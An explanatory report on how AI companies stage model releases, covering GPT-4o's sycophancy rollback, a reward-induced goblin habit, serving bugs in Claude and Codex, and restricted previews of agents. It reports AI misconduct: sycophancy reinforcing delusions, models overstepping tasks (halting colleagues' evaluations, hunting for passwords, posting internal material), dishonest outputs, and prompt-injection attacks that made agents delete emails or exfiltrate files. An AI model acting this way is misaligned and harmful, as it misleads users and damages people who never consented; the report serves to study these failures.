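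OpenAI also extended its checks to more serious conversations. By October, it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognize distress and direct people to real-world support. OpenAI reported that this work reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. It also created new evaluation sets for the launch.

OpenAI's announcements also improved. In March 2025, a month before the faulty update, Willison (2025) complained in *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT* that the release notes for a significant change consisted of a single tweet. In January 2026, OpenAI announced a change to GPT-5.2 Instant's personality instructions in its *Model Release Notes*, and in February it described another adjustment to the model's tone. Previously, users might not have been told about either change.

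It is less clear whether OpenAI kept the promises that would limit its freedom to launch. The sycophancy section of the GPT-5 card gives no score that would stop a release, and OpenAI does not appear to have published an example of sycophancy blocking one or confirmed that the opt-in alpha stage took place. Such a stage could help by bringing in comments as well as ratings, but the volunteers would probably be ChatGPT enthusiasts.

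### The sycophancy that remained

The rollback restored a version from late March that employees called GG, which was also sycophantic, though less so than the version OpenAI withdrew. GG was one of "the last couple of" updates that Altman blamed on April 27 or 28 for making ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to return to an earlier version because it would lose GG's gains in math, science and coding.

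Warnings about sycophancy came before the April update. In March, Altman and other leaders received a surprising number of emails from people who wrote that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to investigate. GG came out on about March 27, so some of these people may have been using an even older version.

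It is hard to tell how much sycophancy the rollback removed, because no one appears to have published comparable scores for HH, GG and the versions before them. Outsiders can't easily produce those scores themselves. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) notes that OpenAI never released a fixed, dated copy of the later GPT-4o. The most recent fixed copy dates from November 2024, before both HH and GG. Developers could use a changing version called chatgpt-4o-latest, but a test of it measured whichever model OpenAI was offering that day.

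The best independent comparison, *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), tested a later version of GPT-4o and GPT-5. Another language model played a user who was drawn to conspiracy theories, showed signs of mania or psychosis, or was developing a pseudoscientific theory. The study ran 14 scenarios of 20 turns each with both models. Two research assistants graded every reply for sycophancy, reinforcement of delusions, escalation and harmful advice, and for good responses such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help.

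In the ordinary ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o produced about three times as much bad behavior per turn as GPT-5, after adjusting for severity. This ratio agrees well with OpenAI's own scores, although the two tests measured somewhat different things. GPT-5 still flattered the simulated user and rarely disagreed with them.

The same study found that test results can depend on how and when a model is tested. GPT-4o behaved almost twice as badly through OpenAI's programming interface, which most researchers use, as in ChatGPT. When the team tested the programming interface again two months later, the model's behavior had completely reversed. The graders' scores agreed only moderately, and a simulated user may not behave like a real person in distress. The threefold difference is large enough that it probably reflects a real improvement, but its exact size is uncertain.

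### Harm from the update and harm from GPT-4o

Reports about sycophancy often treat the four days of the April update and GPT-4o's much longer history as one episode. The best-known evidence from the update is screenshots of alarming replies, some of them from people who were joking or testing the model. Someone may have followed the advice in these replies, but the published examples do not establish that anyone was injured. OpenAI said in April that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so even a small rate of harm could have affected many people.

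The evidence of serious harm is much stronger for ChatGPT over the whole spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine of them went to the hospital, and three died. ChatGPT told a New York accountant that he was living in a simulated reality. Georgetown Law, citing an earlier Times report, describes a user whom ChatGPT told to give up sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication. The Times does not attribute these crises to particular versions of GPT-4o.

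Adam Raine, a California teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025, weeks before the general release of HH, and died in April. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. His parents sued OpenAI in August. A better A/B test of HH could not have prevented those early conversations.

PolitiFact reported that seven other parties sued OpenAI in November over alleged harm from ChatGPT, with claims including wrongful death and negligence. A court would have to decide how far the chatbot contributed in each case. People in a crisis may turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell, and with hundreds of millions of users, some would have had a crisis anyway.

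After releasing GPT-5, OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. This estimate also doesn't show how many people became ill because of ChatGPT, though it gives some idea of how many vulnerable people use it. The transcripts are better evidence of the chatbot's contribution because they record it encouraging particular delusions and dangerous choices. On that evidence, ChatGPT probably made some crises worse, but most of the known harm cannot be blamed on the four-day update alone.

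### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and at first removed the older model from ChatGPT. Many users were upset. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who compared the old model to a friend and "cried all morning", and an English-speaking user who felt they had lost a companion. Others had more practical complaints, such as weaker reasoning or uneven performance.

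OpenAI reversed the decision within 24 hours after paying customers asked it to, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. The company later explained that some of these customers needed time to move creative work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

Their reaction helps explain the April A/B test. The people who missed GPT-4o really did like it, and warmth is different from sycophancy, but the two are hard to separate in training. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained five models to be warmer. The warmer models made errors 10–30 percentage points more often on consequential tasks and were more likely to agree with false beliefs, especially when the user expressed sadness.

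The commercial pressure also remained. According to the Times, Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff in October that the safer version was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. Daily use was one of the measures that had favored HH.

OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT two weeks later. It said that newer models offered more warmth and more control over tone, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that is still probably hundreds of thousands of people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some tried to build their own versions. The model left ChatGPT on February 13 but remained available to developers, according to OpenAI's *Retiring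 GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Withdrawing HH had been relatively easy because people had used it for only a few days and the previous version was ready. By August, people had spent more than a year building habits and attachments around GPT-4o. Fixing a fault that users like can feel like more of a loss to them the longer they have had it.

### The goblin habit

Another of OpenAI's responses to the April update led to a stranger fault. The company had concluded that one default personality could not suit everyone and promised a choice of several. It later offered one called Nerdy, instructing the model to act as a playful, enthusiastic mentor, and used a special reward signal to train models in this style.

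The signal favored metaphors about goblins and gremlins. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first clearly noticed them in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in the investigation of those complaints. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

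The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI found that Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. OpenAI then compared answers to the same training tasks and found that the Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in 76.2% of the datasets it audited.

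This explained the goblins in Nerdy mode, but they also appeared in answers to users who had never selected it. OpenAI found that mentions rose at nearly the same relative rate with and without the Nerdy instructions, even though it had applied the reward only when those instructions were present. Reinforcement learning changes a model that all the personalities share, so a habit learned in one can appear in another. OpenAI also used some of the model's own answers in later supervised fine-tuning, and when those answers mentioned goblins, the model was trained to mention them too.

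Using goblins in metaphors is much less dangerous than praising someone who has stopped taking medication. It is also far easier to measure, since a computer can count the word "goblin". Even so, finding the cause took several months from the first investigation. An A/B test might well have missed the habit, because it became annoying only with repetition. A single goblin can be charming, and users had no reason to mark down an otherwise good answer for it.

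OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had already begun training. Employees who tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, immediately noticed its references to goblins, so the company added an instruction to suppress them. It also published a command that lets users remove the instruction.

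## Rollouts to a small share of users or traffic: Tesla's driving beta and Claude's serving bugs

OpenAI's A/B test of GPT-4o compared two versions to see which users preferred. A percentage rollout also runs two versions side by side, but mainly to check whether the new one is broken, and it works best when the fault is obvious. In October 2021 Tesla sent a faulty update to about 11,700 cars, and drivers began reporting problems the next morning. In August 2025 a bug in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models degraded a small share of answers for more than three weeks before it spread, and Anthropic needed its users' complaints to find it.

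### How a percentage rollout works

The developer can roll out a new version to a share of users or a share of requests. To assign users, it can, for example, turn each account name into a number from 0 to 99 and give the new version to everyone whose number is below 5. Those people keep the new version, and raising the limit to 20 adds others without switching anyone back. If the developer assigns requests instead, a load balancer, the program that spreads traffic over many servers, sends 5% of all messages to servers with the new version, regardless of who wrote them.

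Whether a developer assigns users or individual requests to a new version affects how many people encounter a fault, and how often. Suppose a million people send 50 requests each, and a version that always answers badly receives 1% of the traffic. If the developer assigns users, 10,000 people get 50 bad answers each. If it assigns requests, each person's chance of at least one bad answer is 1 − 0.99^50, or 39.5%, so about 395,000 people get an average of 1.3 bad answers each. The total is 500,000 bad answers either way.

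When a fault affects only a few of each user's requests, nobody is stuck with a broken service, but the fault is much harder to recognize. Someone who gets 50 bad answers in a row knows that something is wrong, but someone who gets one in 50 will probably put it down to chance and try again. The developer also can't check whether people with the new version complain more or leave sooner, because everyone uses both versions.

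The two versions can also affect each other. Google's engineers warn that an answer from the new version may change the user's next request, which may then go to the old version. This happens all the time with a chatbot, because each request includes the conversation so far. If a faulty server gives a bad answer at the third turn, a healthy server still receives that answer as input when it generates the fourth.

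The developer watches a short list of measures to decide whether the rollout can continue. Google recommends a dozen at most, chosen for how well they reflect problems that users would notice. For a website, good measures include the share of failed requests and the response time. Processor use is a poor measure because it can rise without harming users, and operators who get too many false alarms may start ignoring the check. The developer should compare the new version with the old one at the same moment, because comparing Monday's results with Sunday's would mix the effects of the update with those of the working week. The developer stops the rollout if the two versions' error rates differ by too much.

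If nothing triggers a halt, the share grows. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a guide to its testing product, describes a first phase of a few hours to a day, followed by steps such as 10%, 50% and 100%. The first group is large enough to show a fivefold rise in crashes or a 200-millisecond delay, but subtler comparisons require the larger stages. A chatbot that has become slightly worse at programming would therefore pass the first stage easily, and many people would already have the new version by the time a developer could measure the decline.

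### Tesla's weekend of false braking

Tesla offered an unfinished version of its driver-assistance software, called Full Self-Driving (Beta), to a limited group of owners. Late on October 23, 2021, it sent them version 10.3. Some cars then gave false collision warnings or braked for no reason. Tesla described the fault to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021).

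The fault began when a car woke from Sentry Mode, in which a parked car monitors its surroundings, or from one other standby mode. One of the car's two computer chips sleeps in these modes, and the update could disrupt communication between the chips when the sleeping one woke. The neural networks that analyze video on that chip then ran less consistently than they should. They could calculate negative speeds for other vehicles, presumably indicating that a car ahead was moving toward the Tesla, and the emergency braking system responded.

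Tesla began receiving reports on Sunday morning, at most about half a day after the release. Within hours, it canceled the update for cars that had not installed it. On the others, it switched off the collision warnings and automatic braking, restored earlier software, or did both. By that evening, its engineers could reproduce the fault reliably and had written a fix. They tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning, about a day and a half after the release.

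Tesla decided on a recall on Tuesday. Its original filing with NHTSA, on October 29, covered 11,704 vehicles, all but 17 of which already had the correction. In December, Tesla amended the report, raising the total to 11,728 and stating that all of them had been repaired by November 12. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries. This was probably partly luck, because sudden braking can easily cause a rear-end collision. The emergency fix was also risky, because cars with automatic braking switched off could not brake automatically in a real emergency.

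Drivers noticed the fault quickly because the car braked, sounded a chime and displayed a warning. The trigger was also common, because owners who use Sentry Mode wake their cars from it whenever they drive off. These drivers had agreed to test unfinished software, so they had a reason to report problems to Tesla.

Even so, Tesla received only 39 reports that might relate to the fault, about one for every 300 cars. At that rate, an initial release to 1,000 cars would have produced about three reports on average, with a 96% chance of at least one. Tesla could probably have found the fault with less than a tenth of the cars, though perhaps a few hours later. Its chronology does not describe a smaller initial release within the beta group.

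### Three bugs behind Claude's worse answers

From late August 2025, many programmers complained that Claude had become worse at writing code. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints*, one user wrote that Claude had ignored its own plan, and others wrote that it had lied about the changes it had made. Some suspected Anthropic of secretly reducing quality to save computing power. Anthropic denied this and traced the problem to the systems that run its models.

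Anthropic took a while to separate the causes. Its *Model output quality* (2025), a series of public incident notices, listed two bugs on September 9, while the company was still investigating other complaints. The company's full postmortem on September 17 described three bugs, which InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarizes.

One bug was a routing error: a mistake in how the service handled the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, sent some requests to the wrong servers. From August 5, this degraded a small percentage of answers from Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic's mid-sized model. The share began to rise on August 29, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.

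That figure counts requests. The number of people affected depends on how the service assigned requests to servers. If it chose a server independently for each request, someone who sent 20 requests in that hour had a 97% chance of getting at least one bad answer. If it kept sending the same person to the same servers, fewer people had trouble, but some of them got only degraded answers. Those people would have had good reason to think Claude had suddenly become worse, while others who tried the same prompts saw nothing wrong.

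A separate misconfiguration on TPUs, Google's AI chips, caused errors when Claude generated tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Users could get odd characters or broken code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. The bug affected the larger models Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

This bug very probably came from an ordinary software rollout. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, quotes an Anthropic notice that a rollout of its inference stack, the software that runs its models, had degraded Opus 4.1 for 56.5 hours. The dates match those of the corrupted output. Anthropic fixed the problem for Opus 4.1 by rolling back the change, but it continued for Sonnet 4 users for about five more days.

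The last bug was hidden in a compiler, the program that translates a model's calculations into instructions for a particular chip. Before choosing each token, a server can narrow the options to the k most probable ones, and an approximate method does this faster than an exact one. The bug made the approximate method give wrong results on TPUs. If a model gives a closing bracket a 90% probability and this step drops it, the server has to choose an unlikely token instead, and the rest of the answer continues from the mistake. The bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, for almost two weeks.

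### Why Anthropic's checks missed the bugs

None of these bugs reliably produced an error message. When Claude Fable 5.2 began failing on an unusual number of requests in November 2026, Anthropic announced a fix six minutes after announcing its investigation, according to *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). The routing error, by contrast, lasted 30 days. Bugs that don't cause a crash are common. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis of 929 bugs in five programs that run language models, in which more than 35% caused something other than a crash, such as wrong output or a program that hung.

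Compiler bugs are especially hard to find by testing in advance. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google tests its compiler for TPUs. Running its nearly 200,000 test cases on every supported type of hardware takes well over a million test runs. Some bugs still escape, because the compiler can combine operations, data sizes and settings in far too many ways to test. The team now also checks calculations taken from real workloads and uses groups of AI agents to search for faults. It has fixed more than 142 bugs, and 103 further findings are under review. These results make it less surprising that a bug like the one that affected Haiku could stay hidden, though the paper does not analyze that bug.

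The routing error was also harder to see because it affected a small share of traffic. From August 5 to August 29, the error was in effect an accidental first stage of a rollout, and it lasted far longer than most planned first stages. When a fault is hidden among normal results, Google's remedy is to plot the new and old versions separately. But this fault had no version number, and engineers who didn't know that some requests were going to the wrong servers had no reason to plot those requests separately.

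Anthropic also runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, which multiplied the combinations it had to check. The company said the bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, which produced "a confusing mix of reports". Its internal checks did not catch the bugs promptly, and it said detailed user reports helped isolate them.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, continuous quality monitoring in more places, and better tools for investigating users' reports without compromising their privacy. The programmer Mike Hearn, quoted by InfoQ, criticized the apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks of individual pieces of code. His criticism is reasonable for the compiler bug, because a test could compare the approximate choice of tokens with the exact one and report any large difference, if it ran on the right chip with the right settings. Broad evaluations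 find such a specific error more slowly, but they can also detect faults that no programmer thought to test for.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

The following March, users began complaining again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. By April 14, Fortune was covering the complaints (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*). About nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed them to three changes in the software around the model.

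On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning that Claude Code did before answering, because some users had been waiting so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users could raise it, but most kept the default. Many found the results worse, and Anthropic reversed the change on April 7. The software worked as designed, so this was a misjudgment of what users wanted rather than a bug.

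On March 26, Anthropic changed Claude Code to make old sessions cheaper to resume. If a user returned after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's earlier reasoning once, but a bug made it do so at every later turn as well. Claude kept working but lost its record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

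On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction to the system prompt that limited most final answers to 100 words and the text between actions to 25. Several weeks of internal testing had found no decline. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations while removing lines of the prompt one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop. The company removed the instruction on April 20.

The bug that deleted reasoning is the most informative case because it got past code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most sessions even when employees tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

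Anthropic called sessions left idle for an hour a "corner case", but in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a comment on Anthropic's post, Willison (2026) reported doing most of his prompting in such sessions. A test suite that starts each task in a fresh session would never have triggered the bug.

The changes also overlapped. From March 26 to April 7, some users had a model that both reasoned less and kept forgetting its reasoning, while others had only one of these problems. The combined effect looked like a general decline that came and went. Google's engineers advise against evaluating several new versions at once because they then can't tell which change caused which result.

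It is hard to find much evidence that the 2025 reforms helped. Anthropic could immediately rule out the systems that had failed the previous summer, which suggests better monitoring, but those systems were working properly this time, so the monitoring was not really tested. Neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its employees' use reproduced the faults at first, and the company again credited users, particularly those who sent reports through a feedback command or posted reproducible examples. The new evaluations may have covered the models and servers well but left gaps in testing the product built on top of them.

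This time Anthropic promised to change its release process. More employees would use the exact public version of Claude Code, and the company would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the tool's system prompt. It would also gradually roll out any change that might make Claude less capable, with a soak period in which it holds the release at one stage and watches for slow or rare problems. A soak period would help catch a bug like the deleted reasoning only if it included users who returned to old sessions and a measure that could detect forgetfulness.

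### Telling a real decline from a perceived one

Users also complain when a model has not changed. In 2023 many accused OpenAI of making GPT-4 less intelligent, and Claude users made a similar complaint in August 2024. OpenAI denied making major changes, and many observers thought people had started noticing flaws once the novelty wore off. Even in his post on the confirmed fault of August 2025, Willison noted that such complaints often turn out to be unfounded.

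The number of complaints is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has a defect. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou, 2026) classified 38% of Reddit posts about AI chatbots and models from October 2022 to December 2025 as negative and 20% as positive, so a developer should expect plenty of criticism in an ordinary week. Over the two years to late 2025, the negative share of posts about Anthropic's models fell from 49% to 27%, even though that period included the three serving bugs. A sudden rise in one complaint is more informative than general unhappiness.

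In October 2025, OpenAI investigated user reports that its programming agent Codex had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo with OpenAI's Codex team, 2025) reported that neither staff use nor the main product statistics had shown a problem. OpenAI moved all employees to the setup its customers used, removed more than 60 feature switches that could give users different versions, and linked each complaint to the hardware that had produced the answer. It also looked for correlations between users' return rates and details such as the model, software version, time of day and server.

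The team found several small faults and no single large one. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, so OpenAI stopped using it. A bug that could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also became less accurate each time it summarized a long conversation to make room for more text, and a growing share of sessions needed these summaries. Users were also connecting more tools to it. Many users may have been getting worse answers from an unchanged model because they were giving it harder work.

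Linking complaints to hardware helps separate these explanations. If novelty is wearing off, complaints should come from every group of servers at similar rates. If one group has a far higher rate than the others and its users are otherwise similar, the developer should look for a fault there.

A more direct method is to give the old and new versions the same questions. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapted a statistical test from 1947 to do this. The test counts only the questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong. The old version is right on b of these and the new version on c. If the two versions are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favor either one, so b should behave like the number of heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

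Suppose each version answers 10,000 questions. The old one gets 50% right, the new one gets 49%, and they disagree on 1,000 questions. Then only the old version is right on 550 questions (b), and only the new one is right on 450 (c). A fair coin tossed 1,000 times would give 550 or more heads less than once in 1,000 attempts, so the decline is almost certainly real. An analyst who compared only the two percentages, as if each version had answered different questions, would calculate a standard error of about 0.7 points and conclude that the 1-point drop could easily be chance. In experiments at Amazon, Kübler and colleagues could detect drops as small as 0.3%.

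A precise test still has to include the conditions that cause the fault, such as sessions left idle for more than an hour. The developer also has to send the test questions through the same servers and software that customers use. Otherwise, the model may pass the test while customers get answers from a broken copy.

Outsiders can run some checks themselves. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, published in December 2025, describes hourly tests of 189 services from 10 providers over more than four months. The researchers requested a single token from each service and compared its reported probabilities with earlier ones. They found widespread undisclosed changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a method for continuous checking that repeats a fixed set of prompts and accumulates evidence over time. Both methods can reveal that a service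 has changed, but the change may be an improvement, so someone still has to test whether the answers got worse.

OpenAI investigated carefully but appears to have missed a fault in Codex. The developer johnzfitch later traced the fault to a change in how the program starts, which shipped on October 1, 2025, a month before OpenAI published its findings (johnzfitch, in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*). This is the developer's own account, and the fault may have affected only some users. OpenAI received the report, with a way to reproduce the problem, on January 8, 2026, and a fix followed the next day.

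## Restricted previews of AI agents and powerful models

Anthropic's serving bugs mostly wasted programmers' time. An AI agent, which can click, type, run programs and change files for a user, can also do lasting damage, including to people who never agreed to test it. AI companies have therefore often given agents and very capable models to selected users first. Anthropic let 1,000 subscribers try a browser agent in August 2025. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both initially withheld new models from the public, mainly because criminals might misuse them. The companies have published very little about the behavioral faults that these outside users found.

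### Harm to people who never joined

A user can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but an agent may delete a colleague's files or email a client's contract to a stranger before anyone notices the mistake. Rolling back the release prevents further mistakes but doesn't restore deleted files.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, describes an incident at the company. A researcher asked an early version to stop one evaluation that was no longer producing useful results. Despite specific warnings to be careful, the model stopped all similar evaluations, including other people's.

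The number of users is therefore a poor measure of an agent's exposure. Suppose that a preview has n sessions, that each has a chance p of a harmful action, and that such an action harms m people besides the user on average. The expected number of people harmed is

n × p × (1 + m)

If each session is equally likely to go wrong, 1,000 sessions in which an agent can damage a database of 10,000 customers put about 100 times as many people at risk as 100,000 sessions in which it can damage only the user's own notes. A company that previews an agent therefore has to limit what the agent can access as well as who can use it.

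### Anthropic's browser pilot

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* opened a waitlist for an extension that let Claude read web pages, click buttons and fill in forms in the user's browser. The company wanted 1,000 trusted testers on its Max plan whose computers held nothing safety-critical or especially sensitive.

Its main concern was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document. The model receives both the user's request and the page's contents as text, so it may treat a sentence on the page as an order. If a user asks for a summary of their inbox, one message could contain an instruction to forward the others to a stranger. The attacker is misusing the agent, but this is also a behavioral fault, because the user has done nothing wrong and the agent is following the attacker's instructions.

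Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of the attacks succeeded. In one, an email claimed that messages needed deleting for "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. Anthropic then rewrote the system prompt, blocked some types of website, such as financial services, and began testing classifiers, separate programs that look for suspicious instructions. With the new safeguards, the success rate fell to 11.2%. On a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, such as invisible form fields, it fell from 35.7% to zero.

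Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". Someone who faced ten such attacks would have about a 70% chance of falling victim to at least one, if the attacks were independent. However, the testers used an autonomous mode that Anthropic did not recommend. By default, the extension asked the user before it bought, published or shared anything, which should have stopped some of the attacks. The rate also applies only to sessions that contain an attack, and most web pages contain none.

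The 11.2% figure is also imprecise. With 123 independent cases, the 95% confidence interval would be about 6% to 17%, and it should be wider here because many cases were variations on the same scenario. The improvement was probably real, but the test was too small to show whether the safeguards stopped a third or two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

### What the pilot's users added

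All of these results came from company testers before the pilot. Anthropic argued that it still needed outside users, because internal tests could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the forms that malicious content takes in practice.

Anthropic has not published a list of what the pilot users of Claude in Chrome found. *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, the 2026 announcement that opened the extension to all paying subscribers, describes a growing library of attacks collected from automated attackers, outside red-teamers and "real-world monitoring". The last category may include attacks on pilot users, but the announcement gives no example or number.

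A small pilot is a poor way to find prompt injections. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 1,000 users sent the agent to 500 pages and that one page in 100,000 contained an attack. The pilot would have encountered about five attacks, and at an 11.2% success rate it could easily have ended without a successful one. Attackers also had little reason to write instructions for a product with 1,000 users. They have much more reason once millions of people use it, so a pilot without incidents is weak evidence that a general release will be safe.

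Paid attackers can fill some of this gap. By the general release, no attack in the original test set succeeded against Anthropic's newest models, even without extra safeguards, so the company replaced the test with stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. Without extra safeguards, those attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, and 3.8% against the newer Opus 5. The best safeguards available in November 2025, which had been developed against earlier attacks, lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 only to 16.7%.

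With newer safeguards, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5, all in low-severity scenarios. Anthropic also gave the agent more freedom at general release by having a classifier approve actions it judges safe, although users can switch back to manual approval. The pilot's findings about users confirming risky actions therefore apply less to the product most people now have.

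### Claude Cowork and a known flaw

On January 12, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, a general agent for office work, as a "research preview". At first, only Max subscribers, who pay $100 or $200 a month, could use it, according to Willison (2026).

Two days later, the security company PromptArmor showed in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that a prompt injection could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker. The company traced this to a "known-but-unresolved" weakness in how Anthropic isolated the environment where Claude runs code. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* also reports that the weakness was known before Cowork existed.

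The demonstration did not show that anyone had stolen files. But it is hard to credit the preview with finding a flaw that Anthropic could have fixed before letting anyone in. Similarly, a Bing Chat user had complained in writing before Microsoft opened its waitlist. Cowork made the old flaw more serious because people were now giving the agent folders of work documents, which often contain other people's private information.

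*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported on January 16 that Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating Cowork's virtual machine, the walled-off computer in which the agent works, to restrict its access to files. Anthropic made Cowork available to subscribers on the $20 Pro plan the same day (Willison, 2026), within two days of the disclosure and apparently while it was still deploying the fix.

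### Mythos Preview and its partners

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and write programs to exploit them. Through a program called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model only to organizations that maintain important software and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity. It wanted to give defenders time to repair their software before criminals had a similar tool.

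The model also had behavioral faults. Anthropic's employees had used early versions since February 24, and the company recorded a few dozen significant incidents. In most of them, the model took reckless steps to complete a task, such as searching a computer for passwords it had not been given. In one case, an employee asked for help with some code, and the model posted internal material on a public website. Anthropic changed the model's training several times in response and saw no equally severe incidents with the final version.

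Some outside partners had used the same early versions, but Anthropic says this small pilot produced no reports of serious incidents. The first of two likely reasons is the small number of sessions. Anthropic's monitoring found clearly dishonest behavior in less than 0.0002% of the model's outputs during internal use. At a rate of two in a million, a pilot of 100,000 outputs would have only about an 18% chance of containing a case. The chance would reach 95% at about 1.5 million outputs.

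Anthropic was also better able to notice faults when its own employees used the model. It used automated monitoring to search their sessions for suspicious actions, while the evidence from partners consisted of what they chose to report. An engineer whose task succeeded may never learn that the agent tried to get around a restriction along the way, so partners may have encountered some of these faults without recognizing them.

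The April system card was published the day Anthropic announced the restricted release, so it could not cover what Glasswing's members found afterward. The company does not appear to have published a separate account of behavioral faults from those two months. Anthropic also urged partners not to use the model where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse damage. The advice was sensible because the damage could reach a partner's customers, but it kept the model out of some of the situations where its faults mattered most.

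### What changed before Fable 5

On June 9, about two months after the restricted release, Anthropic launched a newer model of the same class in two versions: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, a restricted version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic said the main change that made Fable 5 suitable for the public was a set of classifiers against misuse. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and some of the flagged requests were harmless.

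These classifiers do little to prevent reckless actions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 found that the underlying model still occasionally took destructive actions to complete a task, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8 did. Pilot users reported rare cases in which the model wrongly treated a risky action as approved. They also complained that it stopped long tasks early and wrote densely. Anthropic considered none of this feedback "fully novel". It combined comments from employees and outside users, so readers can't tell which group noticed which problem.

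The new model was also worse than Mythos Preview at resisting prompt injection in a browser. In a test with 129 simulated environments and ten attempts in each, attacks that reached the model succeeded 29.7% of the time without safeguards, compared with 5.9% for Mythos Preview. The safeguards then in use reduced these rates to 6.5% and 2.0%. Anthropic developed updated safeguards that stopped every attack in the test, but it was still planning to deploy them across its products when it released Fable 5 to the public.

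Two months of restricted use of Mythos Preview could not have exposed this weakness, because that model did not have it to the same degree. As with Google's AI Overviews, the new audience used a different model from the one previewed.

Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 soon after launch and later restored it. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) refers to US government restrictions on both models, so the suspension is not evidence that Anthropic had found a new behavioral fault.

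### GPT-5.6 and the deleted files

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5.6, had a much shorter preview. Citing security, the White House's cyber and science offices asked the company to limit the model to a small group of government-approved partners. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The preview began on June 26 with around 20 companies.

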